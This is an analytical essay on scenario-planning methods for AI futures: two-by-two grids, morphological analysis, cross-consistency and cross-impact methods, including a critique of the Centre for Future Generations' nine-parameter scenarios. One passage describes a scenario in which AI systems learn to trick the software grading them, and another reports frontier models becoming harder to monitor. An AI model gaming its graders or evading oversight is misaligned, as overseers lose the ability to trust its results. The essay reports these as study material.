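# Systematic methods for finding neglected scenarios in the space of AI futures

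## What makes an AI future neglected, and how could anyone tell?

Scenario planning means describing several ways the future might go, so that an organisation can prepare for more than the one it expects. *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), the European Environment Agency's review of 52 works on how scenarios perform, dates the technical use of "scenario" to the late 1950s. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, were then defining states of the world in which a weapons system or military strategy would have to work. Companies later took up the practice, most famously Royal Dutch Shell, and governments and international bodies now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

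A published set of AI scenarios usually covers only a handful of the many possible futures. Researchers have proposed several systematic ways of searching the rest. In some, they list combinations of features and rule out the impossible ones, or score how strongly developments promote one another. In others, people or computers look for ways to make a plan fail, or researchers question forecasters with good records or look for gaps in published work. All of these methods rest on the assumption that some futures are neglected, and testing that assumption requires a definition of "neglected".

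### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes one possible course of events, or the state in which events end, without any claim that it is likely. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found more than two dozen definitions and settled on one much like this. They distinguish accounts of an end state from "future histories", which tell how the world got there. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, concluded that planners prepare scenarios in sets, to coexist as meaningful alternatives to one another. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the government foresight body Policy Horizons Canada, offers its four scenarios "not as predictions, but as tools".

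A forecast states a probability or a value for a defined outcome by a defined date. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, note that a forecast's target commonly has to be specific enough to check without argument. One of their examples is from a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997.

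Nobody can mark a scenario in that way, because every added detail lowers the chance that all of it will come true. If a story has five turns, and each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 17 per cent. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely as details are added, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The European Environment Agency cites work by Schoemaker suggesting that scenarios may owe some of their persuasive power to this fallacy.

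### How large the scenario space is

A parameter is a feature of the future that can take several values, such as the pace of AI progress (slow or fast) or the number of firms that control the leading systems (few or many). The scenario space is the set of all combinations of those values. Its size is the product of the number of values each parameter can take, so ten parameters with two values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh doubles the total. Ten parameters with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

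Scenario exercises produce very few of these. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual number at three to six. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI; Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) puts it at two to eight, compared with 30 to 50 for scenario network mapping. This less familiar workshop technique links many scenarios in a causal diagram. Even 50 scenarios would be under 5 per cent of 1,024.

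The raw count overstates how much is lost, because many combinations are impossible and many others differ in ways that wouldn't affect any decision. Still, a group that writes four scenarios has left out nearly everything, and it may not know why it left out what it did.

### The two-uncertainty workshop

The most common way to arrive at four stories is a two-axis grid, which Pierre Wack developed at Shell in the 1970s and the consultancy Global Business Network later spread. Bishop and colleagues complain that the grid is so dominant that most practitioners do not know of the two dozen or so alternatives.

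Roth and colleagues reproduce a standard eight-stage version of the procedure from a 2011 handbook by Wright and Cairns. The group agrees on an issue and a time horizon. Members work first alone and then together to list the forces they think will drive events, and then sort those forces into clusters. For each cluster they define two extreme but plausible outcomes. They then rank the clusters by impact and by uncertainty, and take the two that score highest on both. The extreme outcomes of those two clusters label the rows and columns of a two-by-two grid. In the last stages the group collects details for each cell, and small teams turn the cells into stories with events, dates and actors.

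The United Nations Development Programme teaches the method with an example close to AI. One axis is the pace of technological adoption and the other is social cohesion. The cell that combines fast adoption with low cohesion describes a world of technological elites and marginalised communities.

Most of the narrowing happens when the group ranks its factors. Those below the top two can reappear only as details in a story. If the group began with ten yes/no factors, each of the grid's four cells covers 256 combinations, and the story written for that cell picks one. The handbook mentions a third factor, but only as a substitute when one of the cells looks implausible and the first two factors therefore seem to depend on each other.

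Recent work on AI follows the pattern. OECD (2024) crosses safety and responsibility with inclusion and access to get four scenarios for the global governance of AI. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) crosses AI advancement with workforce readiness. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, places five scenarios by speed of progress and concentration of development. Another OECD paper, *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), varies only the pace of progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six critical uncertainties into five narratives, though six uncertainties with only two values each would allow 64 combinations.

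An advantage of the grid is that readers can keep all four stories in mind. The stories may not need to cover every possible future, since a main purpose of the exercise is to unsettle managers' assumptions. In workshops summarised by the European Environment Agency, Groves and colleagues tried several formats on the managers of a Californian water agency in 2008. The managers found traditional scenarios the easiest to understand and explain, but less informative for planning than scenarios derived by computer analysis.

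### Does the practice narrow the view?

The best-known count comes from van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt, who in 2005 compared how scenario studies handled discontinuities, meaning sharp breaks from the existing course of events, such as the collapse of communism in Europe. Their sample, as reported by the European Environment Agency, was 22 studies, of which 11 included a discontinuity. Seven of those 11 aimed to raise awareness, and four aimed to help their audience see where it could influence events. Ten used an intuitive process, which relies on group discussion and qualitative knowledge, and one used a formal process. No study based on a computer model included a discontinuity. Van Notten (2005) concludes in the doctoral thesis *Writing on the Wall* that scenarios "do not consider the idea of discontinuity as a matter of course".

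The sample was small, only half of its studies left out discontinuities, and a study can have good reasons to leave them out, such as a client who asked about next year's demand. The split between intuitive and formal work is a bigger problem for the hope that systematic methods will prevent neglect, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. We can't tell whether intuitive studies find discontinuities at a higher rate without knowing how many of the other eleven studies were intuitive. "Formal" here also means mainly quantified and model-based work, and fitting a model to past trends is very different from following a procedure for listing combinations.

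A second count supports the same conclusion. In 1999 the Hart–Rudman Commission, a United States body on national security, examined 20 scenario studies in its field. All of them tended to extrapolate current concerns and rarely considered possibilities that could produce startling behaviour. Five followed Shell's method very closely and six used variants of it. The other nine had the same fault but used other methods, so the grid cannot be the whole explanation.

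Roth and colleagues object that a two-by-two grid can leave out logically possible combinations. Their example is Bodrožić and Adler's four-cell map of the digital transformation, whose axes run from laissez-faire to proactive public policy and from business process management to collaborative management. An economy can have both ends of either axis at once, or neither. Treating the four ends as separate yes/no features gives 16 combinations, of which the map omits twelve, or 75 per cent. In one of the missing twelve, an entrepreneurial state competes with private entrepreneurs in an otherwise laissez-faire economy, and both styles of management are in use. All twelve are logically possible, but some may be of no interest to anybody. Roth and colleagues accept that a two-by-two grid is enough when the ends of each axis exclude each other and cover every case.

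Which futures a group overlooks also depends on who takes part. In 2009, 13 researchers met to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, the organisers chose them all because human-level AI was their main research subject, and each tended to favour a roadmap that matched their own work. Instead of a roadmap, the group produced seven milestones, from learning video games to holding ordinary jobs, and placed them on two axes taken from theories of child development. A machine that did advanced professional work but failed at things a small child can do would have had no obvious place on that chart.

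### Four ways to miss a future

A future can drop out of view at different points in this process, and the remedy depends on where.

The earliest way to miss a future is to leave its defining feature off the list of parameters. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) argue in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that debate has focused too heavily on the idea of human-level AI. A group whose only technical parameter is the arrival date of human-level AI can't describe a world in which far less general systems permanently change society, for example by giving authoritarian governments surveillance strong enough to keep dissent suppressed.

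An excluded combination is a future whose parts were all on the list, but which the group rejected as internally inconsistent, meaning that it judged the parts incompatible. For example, a group might reason that fast AI progress takes enormous sums of money, that only a few firms have such sums, and that fast progress under widely dispersed control is therefore impossible. If copying the leading systems turned out to be cheap, the group would have excluded a future that could happen. Postma and Liebl (2005), as summarised by the European Environment Agency, argue that the axis method systematically excludes surprising or paradoxical developments in this way.

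An outcome is underweighted when people considered it but gave it too low a probability for it to attract attention. For example, a panel might put the chance of AI agents disabling a national payment system within three years at 1 per cent when the evidence supported 10 per cent. A ministry that reads only about outcomes above 5 per cent would then not read about this one.

The last kind is the discarded candidate, a scenario that one person generated and another cut. A team might draft thirty outlines, including one in which AI research stalls while existing systems reorganise most office work. An editor reducing the thirty to five could easily drop that one as too similar to the "slow progress" story.

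A bigger search over the same parameters will not find a scenario that depends on a parameter nobody listed, and better probabilities will not restore a draft that an editor deleted. Outsiders cannot tell which loss occurred from the finished stories, which look the same in all four cases. They need the working papers: the full list of parameters, the pairs ruled out and why, the probabilities, and the rejected drafts.

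### Neglected by whom?

A neglected future is one that gets little attention, which does not make it likely or important. In a space of 1,024 combinations, most of those nobody has written about do not merit attention. One group can also neglect a future that another group studies. *Excluded futures* (Raskin and Swart, 2020) gives a clear case from research on the global environment. In 1995 an international team, the Global Scenario Group, began sorting possible futures into three families: gradual change, descent into authoritarianism or collapse, and deep social transformation. Scores of studies have used the scheme, but the official assessments behind negotiations on climate, biodiversity and energy have stayed almost entirely within the first family. Raskin and Swart call this "continuity bias" and attribute it to political pressure on analysts and to models calibrated to gradual historical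 trends. Raskin was lead author of a 2002 report that set out the three families, so he is not a neutral judge of their neglect, but the pattern he describes does not depend on collapse or transformation being probable.

Anyone who claims that a future is neglected has to specify which group has overlooked it or which body of documents omits it. A review of the AI scenario literature can show which futures that literature omits, but not whether engineers, soldiers or novelists have already been discussing them.

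### Testing a method's record

Suppose someone claims that a method finds neglected futures. Four things about its record are worth knowing.

One test of a method is whether it identified something that others had not. Checking this means comparing its results with documents from the same date, since an idea that seems new to workshop participants may be ten years old in a neighbouring field. Another test is whether what it identified later happened, or at least proved possible. A laboratory demonstration can count, because a scenario is not a prediction that its events will occur.

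The number of useless candidates a method produces along with the good one matters just as much. A method that lists all 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no parameters is certain to include the real outcome, so far as those parameters can describe it, but the list gives its users no information. Hits are evidence that a method works only if it finds the real outcome more often than the same number of randomly chosen combinations would. Five random combinations would include it about 0.5 per cent of the time, and a hundred would include it about 10 per cent of the time.

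The remaining test is whether anyone acted on the scenario. Wack reported that Shell's early scenarios attracted much interest but changed no decisions, and other research has found that managers may reject a scenario if they have no means of meeting the threat it describes. There is generally little evidence that using scenarios benefits organisations. The European Environment Agency found one empirical study that measured organisational performance, by Phelps and colleagues in 2001. It linked scenario use to better profits among British IT consultancies, but its results for water companies were mixed, according to one reading. The agency found no study that had thoroughly checked, in retrospect, whether scenario analysis leads organisations to strategies that hold up across many futures.

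The Hart–Rudman Commission's main report famously warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States before those of September 2001. It came true, and the commission's survey of 20 unadventurous studies is some evidence that the warning was unusual. Judging the warning fairly by these tests would also require counting the commission's other warnings and tracing the decisions that this one changed.

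Hindsight makes all of this harder. People who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was, and they see vaguely worded old scenarios as closer matches than anyone would have thought at the time. The published record also favors successes, since most published case studies of scenario planning cover a single case and report that it went well. A warning that people heed may prevent the event and then look like a false alarm.

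A retrospective test applies a method to the information available at some past date and compares the results with what happened next. This avoids selective memory, but the people running the test usually already know what happened. A complete, dated list of candidates, published with a rule set in advance for what will count as a match, provides better evidence.

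## How does morphological analysis list every combination, and what has it found?

A two-by-two grid yields four futures because it uses only two parameters. In morphological analysis, a group uses many more, forms every combination of their values, and removes those it believes are impossible. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed the method in the 1940s for problems in astronomy and engineering. Defence and policy researchers later adapted it to scenarios, and since 2022 at least three groups have applied it to AI.

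### From a list of parameters to a set of survivors

Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, gives Zwicky's five steps. The analyst states the problem concisely, finds every parameter that might matter, and builds a table of all the potential solutions, later called a morphological box. The analyst then evaluates every solution against the purpose and puts the best into practice. Scenario builders use the same box but want to keep a varied set of combinations, whereas Zwicky was usually looking for the best design.

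One of Ritchey's examples has three parameters: the form energy starts in, the form it travels in, and the form it is stored in. Each can be kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal or nuclear, so the box has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cells. A hydroelectric plant charging a battery is kinetic–electrical–chemical, and a combustion engine spinning up a flywheel is chemical–thermal–kinetic. The cells with no familiar name are the interesting ones, because anyone working through the box has to decide whether each is impossible or just hasn't been built.

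A person can read through 125 cells, but not 100,000. In the 1980s, Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz in Switzerland independently published a solution that Ritchey calls cross-consistency assessment. The group judges pairs of values instead of whole combinations. If two values cannot exist together, a computer removes every combination that contains both.

Judging pairs of values takes less work than judging whole combinations because the number of pairs grows much more slowly. Each new parameter multiplies the number of combinations by its number of values, but it adds only the pairs between its own values and those of the existing parameters. Six parameters with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs to judge (15 pairs of parameters, with 25 pairs of values in each). Ruling out one of those 375 pairs removes 625 combinations. A seventh parameter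 with five values raises the combinations to 78,125 but the judgements only to 525. According to Ritchey, 50,000 combinations take 450 to 550 judgements, and usually at least 99 per cent of the combinations are ruled out, which leaves between 50 and 500.

A group can remove that many combinations without judging harshly. Each combination of six values contains 15 pairs, and it survives only if the group accepts every pair. If the group rejected a quarter of the pairs at random, about 1.3 per cent of combinations would survive (0.75¹⁵), or roughly 209 of the 15,625. If it rejected 30 per cent, only about 74 would survive. Real judgements are not random, but a slightly stricter group can still end up with far fewer futures from the same table.

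The Swedish Defence Research Establishment, where Ritchey worked, used the method in the 1990s to rethink the country's bomb shelters after the Cold War. The full table had ten parameters and more than 100,000 combinations. Ritchey prints a reduced version with six parameters and 2,304 combinations. It needs 201 judgements by the formula above, and 45 policies remained after these judgements.

The analysts rejected some pairs because they were logically contradictory and others because of an assumption about the enemy. Giving everyone the same quality of shelter, for example, contradicts giving priority to technical support staff. They also ruled out combining equal risk for all citizens with no geographical priority in building shelters, but only because they assumed the enemy would concentrate on bombing large cities. If the enemy spread its attacks evenly, the two could go together. The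 computer removes combinations containing either kind of pair, so the resulting list doesn't show which exclusions depended on the assumption.

Rhyne named his version field anomaly relaxation. The "field" is the full set of combinations, the anomalies are the inconsistent ones, and relaxing them means removing them. Rhyne's judges marked each pair simply as consistent or contradictory, while von Reibnitz used five levels and the Swedish group varied the scale with the problem. In field anomaly relaxation, the analysts also arrange the remaining combinations in a tree, so that each could plausibly develop from the one before it. Geoff Coyle, a British systems analyst, later used the method to project futures for the South China Sea. Such work shows that a group can carry out the procedure on a political problem, but not that the procedure found something others had missed.

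### Successes and claims in other fields

Most accounts of the method's achievements begin with Zwicky's engines. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) reproduces the table of propulsion systems that Zwicky published in 1962. The table's six parameters have 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 values, which multiply to the 576 combinations usually quoted. Another figure given for Zwicky's jet engines, 36,864, is 64 times as large, so it would have to describe a much bigger table. Some accounts credit the tables with predicting engines before they appeared. Álvarez and Ritchey promote the method and would benefit from reporting such a success, but their description of the 1962 table includes neither the larger figure nor any prediction that came true.

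Even a confirmed match would count as a prediction only if Zwicky had marked that cell, and few others, as promising. The full table almost certainly includes whatever engineers build next from the same elements. Zwicky's fame as an astronomer isn't evidence for the method either, because his study of the Coma cluster, which gave early evidence of dark matter, dates from 1933, and Ritchey describes regular use of the method only from 1940 onwards.

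Engineers continued to use such tables. One in the US National Academies' *Securing the Future of U.S. Air Transportation* (2003) combines entries from separate columns to define families of aircraft power plants. Picking one item from each of two columns gives a family of 20, and the report rules out some of the cycles as physically impossible. These exclusions follow from thermodynamics, so any competent engineer would make the same ones, but nobody has a comparable law for what governments or companies will do.

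The best-known practical success belongs to the Norris Brothers, a Sussex engineering firm that used the method to develop the Bluebird cars and hydroplane, which set eight world speed records. The records are well documented, but the method's role in them rests on Ken Norris's own account, and no Bluebird was built without the method for comparison. A more specific result came from three researchers at Xerox in 1991. They arranged the known devices for controlling a computer in a morphological table, used it to explain why a mouse works better than a pointer worn on the head, and identified a gap where a device better than the mouse was likely to lie. Álvarez and Ritchey do not report whether anyone filled it.

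Álvarez and Ritchey list some 80 published applications of the method, from product design to security policy. They do not claim the list is complete, and Ritchey wrote many of the articles himself. The list is good evidence that people in many fields find the method usable. It does not record projects in which the surviving combinations turned out to be useless, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

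The search for extraterrestrial life offers a clearer case of the method widening a field's view. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) applied it to the next thousand years on Earth to work out what astronomers might look for on other planets. A classic scheme in that field assumes that a civilisation's energy use keeps growing until it captures the output of its star. Only one of the study's ten final scenarios included growth fast enough to lead to expansion between the stars. In three, technology had spread widely, but the planet's atmosphere would look to a telescope just as it did before farming. Others had questioned the assumption of endless growth since the 1970s. The study added a worked-out set of alternatives and predicted what each would look like from a distance.

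### The Centre for Future Generations' nine parameters

The Centre for Future Generations has published the fullest public record of the method applied to AI, describing how it built the five scenarios it released in July 2025. The team first looked for parameters that could change major decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go. It reports finding 25, but its tables list only 22. It then kept nine that it judged to be as causally independent of one another as possible.

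All nine are yes/no statements with definitions, some of them very exact. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents could speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them to do so. "Scalable alignment" means that developers know a method that reliably gives AI systems their developers' goals, even when the systems are too capable for people to check. "Powerful open-weight models" means that anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. The other six cover:

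- economically useful agents
- guardrails good enough to prevent large-scale misuse
- a US lead over China of less than a year
- a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of all competitors
- an escalating strategic rivalry between the US and Chinese governments
- a binding multilateral safety agreement

The team dropped some parameters that other people might have put first. It classed public backlash, the belief that AI systems are conscious, and a Chinese move on Taiwan as "upstream", because they matter mainly through their effects on the core nine. It classed job losses and rapid uptake as "downstream", because they depend on the core nine. A dropped parameter can still come back as a detail, and one of the published endings includes an invasion of Taiwan. But the table doesn't have separate combinations for futures with and without mass job losses from AI.

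Nine yes/no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team then examined pairs and triplets of values and discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It published four rules.

| Combination removed, as printed | Reason given | Combinations removed by this rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI R&D, no scalable alignment | Less capable AI makes alignment less critical | 128 |
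| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no multilateral agreement | The three cannot hold together while companies lead development | 64 |
| Powerful open-weight models, inadequate guardrails | Cases of misuse matter more for policy | 128 |
| Escalating US–China rivalry, no automated AI R&D | Governments would not make AI a security priority without it | 128 |

The rules that mention automated R&D overlap. Together they involve three parameters and leave five of the eight combinations of those three. The front-runner rule leaves seven of the eight combinations of its own three parameters, and the rule on open-weight models leaves three of four. That leaves 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 × 512 = 210 combinations.

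These 210 combinations are a lopsided sample of the original 512. Automated R&D holds in half of the original set but in 168, or 80 per cent, of those that remain. In the other 42, developers have solved alignment and the two governments are not in an arms race. These counts are not probabilities, but they show where the team could still look for a story.

The most questionable rule is the one about rivalry. It excludes an easily imagined world where AI agents handle routine office and military work, research goes no faster than before, and Washington and Beijing each spend more than $10 billion trying to get ahead. The centre reasons that AI would not become a national security priority without the explosive gains that automated research could bring, but governments have raced for many technologies that could not improve themselves.

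The team also left out a future with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. That future is therefore a discarded candidate, although the team removed it at the same step as the combinations it thought impossible. A policymaker deciding whether to restrict open-weight models would presumably want to see the case in which they do no great harm.

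### Two rules that do not match their definitions

The printed rule on open-weight models removes the wrong worlds. The centre defines "guardrails = 0" as guardrails too weak to prevent large-scale misuse, so removing worlds that combine open-weight models with guardrails at 0 removes the misuse that the team wanted to keep. The published stories suggest a notation error. In "Decentralised Mayhem", one of the endings in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a company releases a powerful model, outsiders break its guardrails, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The printed rule would exclude that story. If the rule should have had guardrails at 1, the total stays at 210 but the set of worlds changes. Even then, the rule would match the definition of guardrails only loosely, because that definition covers closed models and biological design tools, not open-weight models.

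The front-runner rule has a similar problem. The table of parameters defines a narrow US lead as the best American developer being less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, but the explanation of the rule describes it as a lead of at least a year. The rule makes little sense under the second definition, since a single American company could easily be a year ahead of everyone, China included. Under the table's definition, a narrow US lead does exclude an American front-runner, but it doesn't exclude a Chinese one, because an American developer that has fallen behind still counts as less than a year ahead. So the rule also removes a future in which a Chinese company leads the world by a year and no international agreement exists, and the centre gives no argument against that future.

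These may be errors in the write-up rather than in the work itself. The centre deserves credit for publishing enough detail for outsiders to find them, since most scenario exercises don't.

### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives by asking which differences would change what a story meant for policymakers. If adding open-weight models to a US–China confrontation left its implications much the same, the team merged the two versions. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts, and the final scenarios differed somewhat from the original narratives.

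The published set has five scenarios with two endings each, and at least two of those ten endings came from that later stage rather than from the 512-cell table. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but reviewers suggested that states might instead settle into a long, polarised stand-off, and this became a separate ending. After Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released strong open-weight models, the team gave its rapid takeoff scenario an ending in which development is more widely spread.

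The published stories also depart from the rules. In the scenario "The Plateau", progress stalls, automated research does not arrive, and companies struggle with systems that learn to trick the software grading them. This world seems to lack a reliable alignment method, so the printed rule on alignment would have removed it. In one of its endings, "A Bright Winter", people use open-source AI widely, cybercrime rises, and large organisations cope. This comes close to the open-weight future that Özcan and colleagues said they had left out, though they do not specify whether the open models pass the 10²⁷ threshold.

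The printed rules removed a combination that matched the real world. In April 2025, when the centre stopped adding new developments, there was neither a scalable alignment method nor AI that could speed up all AI research threefold. There was still no reliable alignment method by December 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models were getting harder to oversee.

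Whether the world is still in a removed combination therefore depends on the threefold speed-up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR calculated from OpenAI's data that a basic measure of model quality had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This suggests that the world is still in such a combination, but the measure tracks a result of research, and more computing power or better human ideas could explain part of the faster improvement.

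If today's open-weight models count as powerful, 2026 looks more like a future the team dropped as less relevant than like "Decentralised Mayhem". CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The British agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them. The centre's threshold for large-scale misuse is more than a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or a 3 per cent change in an election result. Today's open models may not count as powerful, however, because the definition requires 10²⁷ training operations and the best open models trail the closed ones by some months.

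### Who judges the combinations

The British government's AI 2030 scenarios used the same general approach, according to the Centre for Future Generations, which cited their publication as support for its own choice of method. The scenarios are built on five critical uncertainties. With only two values each, these give 32 combinations but 40 pairs of values, so a team would save nothing by judging pairs and could simply read all 32 combinations. The government's choice of the method is also weak evidence that it finds scenarios other methods miss.

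Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a much larger model, with 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. The parameters range from the speed of AI progress to the region where advanced AI first appears. They surveyed people working on AI, risk and security instead of gathering a small group to judge pairs, and received 42 sets of ratings for the impact of each parameter value and 79 for its likelihood.

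Kilian and colleagues scored each pair by averaging the ratings of its two members, without having anyone rate the pair itself. Such an average cannot show whether the two members contradict each other. Respondents gave an AI arms race a likelihood score of 0.67, international cooperation 0.37 and strong governance 0.43. Strong governance therefore scores 0.55 when paired with an arms race but only 0.40 when paired with international cooperation. In a proper cross-consistency assessment, a judge would at least ask whether countries in an arms race would accept strong governance.

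The paper reports that 1,120 pairs remained after redundant and inconsistent ones were removed. However, it lists 47 values in the model, which can form only 1,081 distinct pairs, so the remaining pairs must include repeats or values paired with themselves. A clustering algorithm then grouped the pairs by similar scores, and the four resulting groups became scenarios. The scenario with the greatest impact, "Emergence", combines a fast takeoff, an arms race, centralised control and a date before 2042, all of which respondents had rated as highly disruptive.

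Sorting by score tends to produce worlds in which everything is mild or everything is severe. The four scenarios do include a few less obvious mixtures, such as fairly good governance in a world of competing AI monopolies. But a future that combined a slow transition (impact 0.20) with an arms race (impact 0.86) would not fit naturally into any of them, even though neither value rules out the other. The study is a useful survey of what experts feared in 2022, but it is a much weaker search for neglected combinations than one would expect from its 15 million cells.

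In their study of Earth's next thousand years, Haqq-Misra and colleagues asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write short arguments for and against the consistency of each pair of values. The researchers reviewed the arguments, corrected mistakes and decided for themselves which pairs were consistent. They found that the model saved a lot of time but got some assessments wrong.

The researchers used one table for society and another for technology. The society table had 16 combinations and 20 pairs of values. They rejected 8 of the pairs, which left 3 combinations. The technology table had 360 combinations and 113 pairs, and rejecting 50 of the pairs left 11 combinations. They then matched the remaining combinations from the two tables, dropped the mismatches and merged similar cases. This left 10 scenarios out of a possible 5,760, or 0.17 per cent.

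In this study, too, judging eliminated whole categories. One of the four possible political systems was "rule by none", and every combination containing it failed. People lived without a global political order for most of history, so the absence of "rule by none" from all ten futures over a thousand years deserves more explanation than a low score. The researchers also applied a stricter standard to technology, where only pairs with the top score survived, than to society, where moderate consistency was enough. Someone who reads only the ten stories could not notice either decision. Using a language model may make such losses more likely if people accept its arguments too readily, but it also leaves written reasons for every rejected pair, which human groups rarely produce.

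### What the method misses, and how its users reply

Combining the listed parameters can't reveal one that was left out. Haqq-Misra and colleagues stated openly that they ruled out human extinction before drawing up their tables, because they wanted societies that still functioned. But often nobody knows what is missing. Zwicky's instruction to include every parameter that might be important sets a goal but provides no way to tell when a group has met it.

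Ritchey replies that the method exposes bad inputs. Judges cannot decide whether two values fit together until they agree on what both mean, so Ritchey argues that cross-consistency assessment immediately reveals sloppy definitions and incomplete lists of values. That is plausible for definitions that people discuss together. But the two mismatched rules at the Centre for Future Generations survived several rounds of review, which is evidence that the check doesn't always work. And people discussing how two listed parameters fit together will only notice an unlisted one by luck.

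Judging combinations by pairs can keep impossible futures and remove possible ones. If a country can fund any two of three AI projects but not all three, every pair passes and the impossible combination stays in. Possible futures are removed when two values normally conflict but a third can reconcile them, as cheap copying could reconcile fast AI progress with dispersed control. The Centre for Future Generations partly dealt with the problem by also examining triplets, and its front-runner rule needs three values to work. But nine yes/no parameters give 144 pairs of values and 672 triplets, so checking triplets quickly uses up the effort saved by judging pairs. Cross-impact balance, a related method, scores how strongly each value promotes or hinders the others, not just whether two can coexist.

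A combination also doesn't show the order of events. The centre's parameters record whether something happened, not when, so a safety agreement signed to prevent an arms race falls in the same cell as one signed after years of racing. The difference matters to a government deciding when to negotiate. Ritchey accepts that the judgements concern consistency, not causes, but argues that causal models are of little use for problems with many political and social factors that nobody can measure. In practice, users add the sequence of events afterwards. Rhyne used a tree of successive states, and the Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios year by year. These steps depend on the writers' imagination, as in any other scenario exercise.

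Some critics say that so much structure inhibits creative thought. Ritchey answers that Zwicky's purpose was to push thinking to the limits of the conceivable, and that a full table forces people to look at combinations they would never have proposed. The energy table supports this on a small scale. But when there are thousands of combinations, nobody looks at most of them, because the computer deletes them based on a few hundred judgements.

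It therefore matters a great deal whether two groups would make the same judgements. In 1998, Ritchey was planning to test this by giving identical tables to different groups and comparing the results, partly to learn how a group's make-up affects its answers. A similar test would be easy to run on AI scenarios, because the Centre for Future Generations has published its nine parameters and their definitions. A second team could judge the 144 pairs without seeing the first team's rules, then compare the combinations it keeps with the 210 that the first team kept.

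## How do cross-impact methods decide which combinations hold together?

Cross-impact methods estimate how much one development raises or lowers the chance of another, whereas cross-consistency assessment, the pairwise test in morphological analysis, checks whether two values can exist together. In the original version, from the 1960s, experts state these influences as probabilities and a computer simulates the future many times. In cross-impact balance (CIB), introduced in 2006, experts give each influence a rough score, and a computer keeps the combinations whose parts support one another.

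The difference matters most for futures whose parts usually conflict. A judge who can answer "hinders somewhat" does not have to rule them out.

### From a card game to a computer program

Two American forecasters, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, devised the cross-impact method in 1966. Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* that they first used it in *Future*, a card game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotion. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over. The back listed the effects on other events, for example that event 12 was now 10 per cent more likely and event 53 was 15 per cent less likely. At the end of the game, the events that had happened made up a scenario. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, and sometimes the best investment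 was in an event two or three steps removed from the one they wanted.

Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968. The program ran through the events repeatedly and counted how often each one occurred. Whenever an event occurred, it adjusted the probability P of each other event. Apart from a factor for timing, the new probability was P + sP(1 − P), where s ranged from −1 for a strong hindrance to +1 for a strong boost.

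Gordon and Hayward tried the program on a past decision, the deployment of the American Minuteman nuclear missile, and on the future of transport. Because they supplied the missile estimates themselves and already knew what had happened, a match with the real decision would have been weak evidence for the method. In the transport case, the probability of fast underground trains rose more than that of any other new way of travelling.

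### The limits on a conditional probability

Experts can estimate an event's initial probability as if none of the other events will happen, and let the program add the influence of those events later. More often, according to Gordon, they take the other events into account from the start. Arithmetic then limits which estimates are consistent with one another.

In Gordon's example, event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m 0.60. Out of 100 imagined futures, n occurs in 50 and m in 60. Those 110 occurrences must overlap in at least 10 futures, and they can overlap in at most 50 because n occurs in only 50. Since m occurs in 60 futures, the probability of n if m occurs must lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or 0.17 and 0.83. An expert who thinks that m would make n impossible has to change one of the earlier estimates.

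The general rule follows from the fact that n happens either with m or without it:

P(n) = P(m) × P(n | m) + [1 − P(m)] × P(n | not m)

Here P(n | m) means the probability of n if m occurs. The experts have already given P(n) and P(m). Solving for P(n | m), and setting P(n | not m) first to its highest possible value, 1, and then to its lowest, 0, gives the two limits:

[P(n) + P(m) − 1] / P(m) ≤ P(n | m) ≤ P(n) / P(m)

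If the lower limit comes out below 0 or the upper limit above 1, then 0 or 1 applies instead.

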